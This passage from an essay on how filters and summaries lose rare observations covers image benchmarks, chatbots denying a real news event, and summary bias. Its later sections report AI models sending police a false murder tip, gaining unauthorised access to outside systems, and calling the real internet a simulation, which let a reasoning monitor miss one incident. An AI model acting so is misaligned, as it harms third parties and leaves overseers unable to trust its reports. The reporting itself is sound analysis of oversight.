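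In CounterCount, people scored 97.5% on the altered images. That score is based on the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes, so the 94% from VLMBias is a fairer measure of how well one person does. CounterCount also told both the people and the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. The models improved from 49.5% to 53.8%, while people hardly changed. The students with the playing cards had adjusted after a single surprise, without a warning.

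### Scores since 2025

The original VLMBias scores are out of date. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 31% overall, with 85% on chess pieces but still only 5% on animals. *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research team, ByteDance Seed, reports industry-leading results for Seed 2.0 on "VLMsAreBiased", the name of the VLMBias website. The team's comparison table lists seven scores, from 21.4 to 77.4. If these are percentages on the same questions, the best score has risen from one correct answer in five to more than three in four.

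Part of that rise may be specific to the test, whose images have been public since 2025. CounterCount uses new images, and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9% on the normal ones and 47.5% on the altered ones. Two much smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored higher on the altered images. All these scores are with reasoning switched off, which probably lowers them somewhat. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points.

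CounterCount does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, which are among the strongest of late 2026. These models count well in ordinary photos. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, updated its *Object Counting Benchmark* in November 2026. The tasks include counting the capsules left in a blister pack and the workers in a pit. Claude Fable 5.2 got 92.8% right and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. Prior knowledge can't supply the number of workers in a particular pit, so these models must be getting it from the picture. Results on ordinary photos can't show whether the models still fail on a five-legged dog, but if they do, poor counting will be a much weaker explanation than it was for the models of 2025.

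### From five-legged dogs to real faults

A cracked rail or an unusual injury resembles the altered images in that a small detail contradicts a familiar scene. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the researchers had removed a part, compared with 22–36% when they had added one. This suggests that some real faults may be harder to catch than an extra leg, since many are missing parts, such as a bolt or a guard rail.

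*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a real inspection. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, includes everyday objects, industrial objects and real MRI scans of brain tumours. MRI scanners record the same brain at several settings that make tissue look different. The researchers replaced the tumour area in one scan with the same area from a scan at another setting, and the model has to notice that the tumour and the surrounding brain don't match. Across all the benchmark's domains, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The questions state the usual fact first, which makes the test harsher than VLMBias.

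Sun and colleagues also gave the models a cropped or enlarged view of the important area. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models gained little or did worse. The scans are real, but the mismatch is not a disease and the task involves no diagnosis.

None of these three benchmarks was designed around unedited photographs of rare faults, road signs or injuries, so their scores can't be read as miss rates for such events. The scores may overstate how often models would miss real events, because an altered image changes only one detail, while a real accident often changes much of the scene. Training data may also contain some real examples of a rare injury, and the weather networks forecast severe cyclones far better after training on a few.

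The benchmarks are also too easy in one way, because every question points to the altered part. Someone who uploads a photo of a bridge and asks for a description hasn't told the model to count the bolts. If the description doesn't mention that a bolt is missing, it gives the reader no reason to check the photo. A realistic test would therefore ask open questions about unedited photos, most of them normal. The normal photos are needed to measure false alarms, since a model that reported a fifth leg on every dog would get a perfect score on VLMBias's altered dogs.

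## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

When someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news, it usually has to find the evidence itself, whereas someone asking about a photograph supplies the photograph.

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Fortune (2026) reported that Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours after the attack. That morning Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired magazine, asked four AI services about it. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's service handled the question properly, while ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered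 that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting" and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The raid was too recent to be in any model's training data, so any service that got it right must have searched the web.

Chatbots had made this mistake before. The Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* reports that in the hour after Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, almost all popular chatbots either denied it or declined to answer. By 2026, however, every major service could search the web.

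### Why ChatGPT got it wrong

A model's training cutoff is the date after which it has no training data. For the ChatGPT version that Wired used, this was September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. A web search can fill the gap by adding current pages to the model's input, but it takes computing power and slows the answer. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), explains that services therefore use automated routing to decide, from the question and its context, whether to search. The router is in effect a filter that acts before any news is retrieved, and the companies don't disclose how it works.

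A chatbot can falsely deny an event for three reasons. It may never search, it may search and find nothing useful, or it may find an accurate report that the model then rejects. The software dismisses evidence only in the third case.

The most likely explanation for ChatGPT's denial is that it never searched the web. When CJR's researchers asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training cutoff can't be the whole explanation. CJR's test doesn't rule out that ChatGPT searched on the first morning and found nothing, since less had been published by then. But news organisations had already reported the raid, and two other services answered correctly. OpenAI's logs could show whether ChatGPT searched that morning.

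Perplexity's case is less clear. A spokesperson told Wired that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR explains that it then used less computing power on the answer, which may have relied on old data. Nobody outside the company knows what triggered the flag. If the question's startling content did, the service reduced its checking on a question that especially needed it.

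Nothing published suggests that either service read a report of the raid and rejected it. ChatGPT had probably retrieved no headlines, although its remark about sensational headlines sounds like a rejection. It denied the capture instead of saying that it didn't know. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models admit what they can't answer, accepts a statement that the model has no access to recent developments. A reply that ChatGPT's information ended in September 2024 would have been accurate and more useful.

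Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff. CJR called them a product defect, because the companies advertise current information and users can't see whether a search took place. CJR has the better argument, at least for ChatGPT, because OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose when to search.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a search would find a report of a real event with probability $s$, and would find no confirmation of an event that never happened. If the search comes back empty, Bayes' rule gives

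$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-s)$$

For the capture of a president, $s$ might be 0.99 within a few hours, so an empty search would cut the odds that it happened by a factor of a hundred. For an accident on a building site in a small town, $s$ might be 0.2, so an empty search would cut the odds by only a fifth. If the service never searched, $s$ is zero and the odds don't change.

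*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a system that correctly judged a video of an asteroid hitting the moon to be fake, partly because such an event would be major news everywhere and searches found nothing conclusive. But one of the system's models rejected a genuine construction accident, an impalement on a steel bar, as "highly improbable". A second model treated failed searches as proof of fabrication, even though English-language media may not cover the place where an incident happened.

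Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how often chatbots get the news wrong even when they can search. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with search enabled 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and GPT-5 scored 85.0%. On a single day's questions, accuracy was about 16 points lower when the chatbots had to answer without multiple-choice options.

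The researchers then had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had retrieved nothing useful, a category that combines failed searches with searches that never ran. In another 32.7%, it had found a related source with different details. The chatbot overrode evidence it had retrieved in only 8.2% of the errors, which is 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%. All three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, so these shares are approximate. The questions also weren't chosen for being surprising, and chatbots may reject retrieved evidence more often when the news is startling.

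Local stories were the hardest to find. The chatbots answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with at least 89% in each of the other five languages, partly because they relied on English sources. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but English sources gave 10–12%. A search that finds no reports is therefore weaker evidence against an event in an Indian village than against one in Caracas.

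### When the model has the report

Models sometimes reject accurate reports. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and pictures from that year, but the model insisted that they were fabricated and accused him of using generative AI to trick it, until a Google search corrected its mistake about the date.

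To study such conflicts, researchers usually give a model a document that contradicts something it learned in training. In one 2021 study, models stuck to their own answers about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study they followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. The 2021 study swapped names in existing passages, leaving clues that didn't fit the new names, while the 2024 study used fluent new text.

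Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, ranked by how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. He gave each model one sentence containing a false answer, either at the start of the conversation or after the model had given its own answer. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to ignore the sentence and use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

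| Model | Famous subjects, sentence shown first | Obscure subjects, after own answer | Famous subjects, after own answer | All subjects, told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

Most of the models accepted the sentence unless they had a reason not to. They rejected it more often when they had already committed to an answer and the subject was famous, but the instruction had a much larger effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When he told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document almost every time. A news service that instructs its model to answer from search results should therefore see few rejections, which is consistent with the 1% that Suzgun and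 colleagues found.

Models resist implausible claims more than plausible ones. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, compared believable contradictions with absurd ones. For example, if a model believed that asteroid debris had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a believable passage might say that Mars's gravity had formed them, and an absurd one might say that a dance party had. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it knew, 33.7% when the contradiction was believable, and 71.8% when it was absurd.

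They also tried the opposite instruction, to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 then scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on ones it agreed with, so it was rejecting text it had been told to accept. Jeripity Venkata found almost no such resistance in GPT-5.5, perhaps because his false answers were the right type, such as the name of another real director.

Two other studies are consistent with this. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) finds that models switch to a wrong answer more readily when that answer is highly plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a wrong value persuaded nine models doing arithmetic more strongly when they had already given it more support.

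This resistance is mostly sensible, because absurd claims are nearly always false. But the tests used false or absurd documents, so they can't show how often a model rejects a true report of something rare. The capture of a president is surprising in a very different way from a dance party on Phobos. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs’ Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents change models' answers least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This finding is more worrying for news, because who governs a country is such a fact.

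The best evidence against widespread rejection comes from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026). The study asked nine open models to turn short data records about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true and some false, into sentences. Sentences based on false records scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale of faithfulness to the data. The models often couldn't tell which records were false, but the larger ones were almost as faithful to records they had classed as false. In one exception, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the true date, 1620.

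The size of the gap between true and false records also depended on which language model scored the sentences. Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 because it agreed well with human readers. When DeepSeek V4 scored the same sentences, the gap was more than three times as large. A scoring model that marks down improbable statements can make other models look more dismissive than they are.

Restating a record is also an easier task than deciding whether an event happened. For that decision, a model has to weigh its own confidence against the reliability of the source. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right about its own with probability $p$, and a source that is right with probability $r$ gives the other one. The source's answer is the more probable when

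$$r\,(1-p) > (1-r)\,p, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad r > p$$

*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to follow this rule. The model accepted corrections from reliable sources and rejected those from unreliable ones. The more confident it was in its own answer, the more reliable a source had to be for it to accept a correction. But the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and news reports don't include that information.

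By this rule, a single report shouldn't overturn a very confident belief, but several independent reports should, just as a second instrument can confirm a strange reading. Three websites that copy the same agency story count as one report, so a chatbot needs to find sources that checked the news separately.

### The danger of believing too much

A chatbot that accepted every surprising report would spread hoaxes, and the Maduro raid, though real, produced many of them. The EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral pictures of the captured president were fake, some made with Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found signs of AI in pictures and clips of people supposedly celebrating his removal.

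NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

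Chatbots can give different answers based on the same documents, as they did when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, answering a similar question in Mandarin, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

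The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found worse results in an analysis that same month. Several models gave its staff misinformation about fake content and false claims, before and after Full Fact had written about them. Publishing a correction evidently doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

### Testing with true and false surprises

All 15 stories in NPR's test were false, so a chatbot that denied every surprising claim would have done very well. NPR counted an answer as a success if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro opened with a denial and went on to blame misinformation, so it would probably have passed if the raid had been a hoax.

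Refusing to answer can also improve a chatbot's score. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among questions the chatbots answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, so nearly half of the overall increase came from answering more questions. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that ranks models on avoiding positions on topics Russia uses in its propaganda, so a model that avoided positions on everything would presumably rank high.

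A fair test would mix true and false claims that seem equally surprising and compare how often a chatbot confirms each kind:

$$D = P(\text{confirms} \mid \text{true}) - P(\text{confirms} \mid \text{false})$$

A chatbot scores zero if it denies every claim or confirms every claim. The same subtraction gives zero to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado. The test should count "I don't know" separately, because that answer doesn't mislead anyone but leaves the question unanswered.

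The same system can dismiss true events and accept false claims. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. Four leading models scored 88–96% on the original questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. These tests took place a month after ChatGPT had denied a real raid. Making such a system generally more sceptical or more trusting would reduce one error and increase the other, while better checking could reduce both.

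The mix of questions people ask also matters. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 surprising claims, of which 900 are true. If it correctly rejects 75 of the 100 false claims but also denies 5% of the true ones, it will deny 45 real events. More than a third of its denials would then be wrong, even though it would have matched the average chatbot in NPR's test.

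To find the cause of each wrong denial, testers would need to record whether the chatbot searched and what it found. They could then repeat the question with an accurate report included. If the chatbot now confirms the event, the search was at fault, but if it still denies the event, it has rejected the evidence. The raid would suit this test because testers could ask both whether US forces captured Maduro and whether a particular photograph of the capture is real.

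## Language-model summaries of papers, conversations and logs

Someone who asks a chatbot whether US forces captured Maduro has at least named the event. But people often ask for a summary of a thousand documents because they don't know what is in them. If the summary leaves out the one document that matters, they have no reason to look for it.

Every summary has to leave things out. This becomes a problem when the usual ways of judging a summary give almost no credit for keeping a single exception.

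### One report in a thousand

Suppose the maker of an insulin pump has 1,000 fault reports. Ten familiar faults, such as flat batteries and blocked tubes, account for 999 of them, about 100 each. The last report describes a pump that gave a double dose on the night the clocks went back. A language model has to summarise the reports in ten sentences, one fault per sentence.

One natural measure of quality is coverage:

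$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{reports whose fault appears in the summary}}{\text{all reports}}$$

A summary of the ten familiar faults scores 99.9% for coverage. To include the double dose, the model would have to drop one of these faults, and the score would fall to about 90%. A developer who picks or trains a model by this score will get one that leaves out the double dose. Another common measure compares the summary with a list of main points written by a person, so mentioning the double dose raises the score only if that person listed it.

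Asking readers which of two summaries they prefer doesn't solve the problem, because few of them will have read the reports. Someone who read 20 at random would have a 2% chance of seeing the one about the double dose. To readers who haven't seen it, a sentence about one odd report may look like wasted space.

Weighting each report by the harm at stake would change the result. If the double dose counts 1,000 times as much as a familiar fault, the first summary scores 50% and the one that includes the double dose scores 95%. But somebody has to choose that weight from one report of a fault nobody has seen before. Real collections also contain many one-off reports. If 50 of the 1,000 were unique and 49 came from confused customers, a ten-sentence summary couldn't list them all, and the double dose would be as hard to pick out as a real reading among instrument faults.

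Summarising in stages adds to the risk. Software might divide the reports into 20 batches of 50, summarise each batch, and then summarise the 20 summaries. If the double dose has a 70% chance of being kept at each stage, it has only a 49% chance of reaching the final text.

A single word in a summary can show that there was an exception. A careful reader who sees "almost all the reports describe familiar faults" has a reason to ask about the rest, which is lost if the summary is shortened to "the reports describe familiar faults".

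### Scientific papers without their qualifications

Language models often drop qualifications of this kind. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. It tested four models that were in wide use in January 2024, then six newer ones in March 2025.

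A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members it covered, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

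The researchers also tried an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts already had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
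| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstract tests, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though the plausible range runs from an increase of about 10% to a tripling. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they haven't tested this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

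Experts had summarized the 100 full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The pooled summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of a broad conclusion. This is a ratio of odds, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' would. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might do worse than these experts.

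A small change in wording was enough for a summary's conclusion to count as broader than the original. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and a summary counted as broader because it said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. For the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion equals, in every test, the number that switched from past to present tense. The overall rates therefore partly measure the models' choice of tense. One proposed remedy is to make models report results in the past tense, which would lower the rates even if the summaries still left out every dose and time limit.

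The study also measured how broadly conclusions were stated, not whether summaries kept exceptions. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring the latter in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*. They collected 245 news stories with ten articles each and checked whether summaries included information on which the articles differed. GPT-4's summaries covered less than 40% of that information on average. Newer models may well do better, but a point made in one article out of ten is much easier to keep than one report in a thousand.

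### Groups too small to report

Some summaries leave out rare items on purpose. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The system shows patterns in millions of conversations without anyone having to read them.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, describes how Clio summarises conversations. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, summarises each group, and removes any group with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. Finally, another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

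The limit is sensible, since a description of three people with the same rare illness and the same legal problem might identify them. But it also hides anything that has only just begun. Suppose a new kind of failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A study of one million would contain about ten examples, so Clio would withhold the group. The group would have an even chance of reaching 50 only if the study covered about five million conversations. If one user ran into the failure 200 times, the limit on users could still remove it.

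Clio could also place the ten conversations in a large group of ordinary requests that resemble them, instead of in a group of their own. Lowering the limit wouldn't help then, because the ten conversations would have as little influence on the summary as the double dose had among the pump reports.

Single dangerous conversations are handled separately from summaries, by classifiers that check exchanges one at a time and can block them or flag them for review. This process can fail too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 workers at outside vendors had access to Claude with a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the messages people had sent.

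Even a working classifier covers only the dangers it was built to detect. Both channels can miss a new failure that is unlike those dangers and affects fewer people than Clio's minimum.

### Searching a developer's logs

AI companies also keep transcripts of what their models do in tests. Nobody could read them all, so software has to select which ones people see.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other unintended actions on real websites, and calls their impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the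 tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

A filter on the police website certainly played a part. When the police searched the site's records, they found that the tip had been marked as spam and never sent to investigators. The tip was invented, so the mark was right about its content, but it also hid a real and unusual event, which was that an AI model had sent the police an invented tip. Because the website had kept the tip, the police could find it once they knew what to look for.

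The cause of the delay on Anthropic's side is less clear. A filter might have passed over the transcript, a summary might have left it out, or nobody might have searched it yet, and the delay alone doesn't show which happened. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's decision to keep live internet access off in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", so evidently Anthropic had not yet confirmed this in October.

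At least one earlier search had a different scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes automated monitors that checked transcripts of recent evaluations of pre-release models for breakouts from the test environment and for mistakes in how staff had set it up. Haiku 4.5 was already on public release, and filling in a form on a page that the test had sent it to is neither a breakout nor a setup mistake.

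Anthropic has explained much more fully how it missed a different, more serious incident. Its report of 9 September covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, came across the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

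The failure was in choosing which transcripts to scan. The scan couldn't find an incident in a transcript it never received, just as an LHC search can't find a particle in a collision that level 1 rejected. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could select more of them and search again.

The second search began with about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

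Finding all four is encouraging but not conclusive. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time. The four were also alike, since all came from tests that the same partner had built, and a search could do well on them but badly on something unfamiliar. September's statement was also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity". Anthropic considers the actions it reported in October significantly less severe, so the statement could be true whether or not the search had found the false tip.

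The September report also describes a monitor that would have missed an incident even with the right transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught two of the three incidents found in July but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

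People at Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the real internet a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A model's commentary on its own actions works like a summary here, and a monitor that relies on it can miss evidence that is still in the log.

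Outside reviewers may also have to rely on a developer's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the company's internal risk report from August, and they call the review relatively lightweight. But Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for the four cybersecurity incidents, including access to the transcripts.

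### When output becomes input

A summary or a model's answer can end up in a later model's training data, or in the notes someone uses to write the next summary. Any loss of information can then grow with each round.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappeared first, and later the output narrowed until it bore little resemblance to the original data.

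Chance alone is enough to start this. Suppose one item in a collection of 1,000 is unusual. A model learns the proportions perfectly and generates 1,000 new items, and the next model learns only from those. The unusual kind fails to appear at all with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

Once a rare kind has disappeared from the collection, it cannot reappear in later generations. By the same calculation, the probability that it has disappeared is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. The share of a kind that makes up half the collection typically changes by less than two percentage points in a generation.

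The loss is faster if the model favours likely outputs, as it does at a low temperature. If the temperature $T$ acted on whole items, an item with a share $p$ of the data would have this share of the output:

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.7, a share of one in 1,000 falls to about one in 19,000 in a single generation. Real models apply the temperature word by word, so this is only an illustration. Still, it shows why low temperatures make generated training data less varied, even though low temperatures kept the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's test closer to their sources.

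Keeping the original data largely prevents the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found that the damage to a language model was minor when a tenth of the original data stayed in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the results exactly. If $E_1$ is the error of the first generation, the error after $n$ generations is

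$$\text{replacing: } n\,E_1 \qquad\qquad \text{adding: at most } \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

The error grows without limit in the first case but stays below twice its starting value in the second. Experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

These are average errors, though, and an average gives a single exception as little weight as the coverage score did. Keeping the originals from the collection of 1,000 ensures that the unusual item stays in the training data. But if no model reproduces it, it will be one item in 10,000 after nine more generations, and a model may learn very little from it.

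The pump maker faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If each month's summary starts from last month's summary plus the new reports, the double dose is lost for good the first time a summary leaves it out. A later summary can still include it if the company keeps the original reports and goes back to them, especially once a second customer has reported the same thing.

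## What the cases share, and how to keep rare observations visible

Most of the eight cases came to light because the original record survived and somebody had a reason to check it.

| Case | What the filter treated as normal | What it did to the odd item | Did the raw record survive? | What exposed the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone | At least 180 Dobson units | Flagged it and wrote −999 in place of the value | Yes | A jump in flags, then ground stations |
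| Storms of December 1999 | Pressures close to a short forecast | Rejected it or gave it almost no weight | Yes | Neighbouring stations and an analysis by hand |
| GW170817 at Livingston | Data without a loud glitch | Registered no trigger | Yes | The Hanford detector and a gamma-ray burst |
| LHC collisions | Fast particles that decay where the beams meet | Would have discarded it | No, apart from small samples | Simulations of hypothetical particles |
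| Reconstructed scans | Anatomy like that in the training images | Blurred or erased it | Only the frequencies the scanner measured | Fuller scans of the same people |
| Altered photographs | The usual number of legs, stripes or stars | Gave the usual number | Yes | Researchers who had made the alterations |
| Maduro's capture | The world before the training cutoff | Denied it | Yes, in news reports | A journalist who already knew |
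| Summaries and logs | Whatever was common, or matched the search | Left it out | Usually | Comparison with the originals |

The losses happened at different stages, so no single remedy works for all of them. The ozone software and the weather centres received the odd readings but rejected them. A wider limit could help there, as could giving odd readings less weight instead of discarding them. ChatGPT probably never searched for news of the raid, and Anthropic's first scan never received some of the transcripts, so making either system less likely to reject unusual reports would not have helped. A fast MRI scan may not measure the lesion at all.

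The cases also differ in how easy the losses were to notice. Only the ozone software flagged a problem. A reconstructed scan, a chatbot's answer and a summary look normal whether or not something is missing, and people found those losses mainly because they already knew the right answer.

The table can include only suppressed events that someone later discovered, which biases any conclusion drawn from it. Suppose half of all losses leave a raw record, and people eventually discover 90% of the losses with a record but only 10% of those without one. Then 90% of the known cases will have a raw record, although only half of all cases do. So the table can't show that raw records usually survive, or that losses are usually discovered. The missing cases are probably the worst ones, such as a brief event that one instrument recorded and one program deleted. The table also mixes real losses with tests,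 and nobody has shown that an LHC trigger ever discarded a new particle.

### Keep the original and the reason for removing it

Most other remedies depend on a raw record. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, King (2026) recommends keeping raw data whenever feasible and recording every later change along with the software version, settings and code. King argues that processed data are an interpretation, which someone may need to redo after finding an error or a better method. NASA redid its interpretation of the ozone tapes, and ECMWF did the same with data from the storm Martin.

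Reversible filtering requires good records as well as storage space. King wants an explicit scientific reason for every deletion, because an outlier may be "the first observation of a new phenomenon". King also wants a note explaining why each missing value is missing. A reading below an instrument's limit still contains information, and recording it as a blank or a zero destroys that information. If the ozone tapes had recorded "below 180" instead of −999, an outside scientist could have mapped the hole's outline, though not its depth.

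Storage costs vary widely. *SNAD Transient Miner* (Aleo, Malanchev and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a telescope survey in California, produces about 1.4 terabytes a night. A survey can afford to keep that much. The LHC produces the same amount in about a twentieth of a second. Storage is cheap for conversations and medical records, but every stored copy puts someone's privacy at risk.

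A raw record also does nothing until somebody opens it, so the remaining designs are mostly ways of deciding where to look.

### Count discards by place and time

An overall discard rate can hide a much higher rate in one place. Suppose a satellite takes 2% of its readings over one region, and its software normally discards 1% of readings in every region. If the software starts to discard 70% of the readings from that region, the worldwide rate rises from 1% to about 2.4%, which could be mistaken for the effect of an ageing instrument. A table by region would show 70% for that region and 1% for the others.

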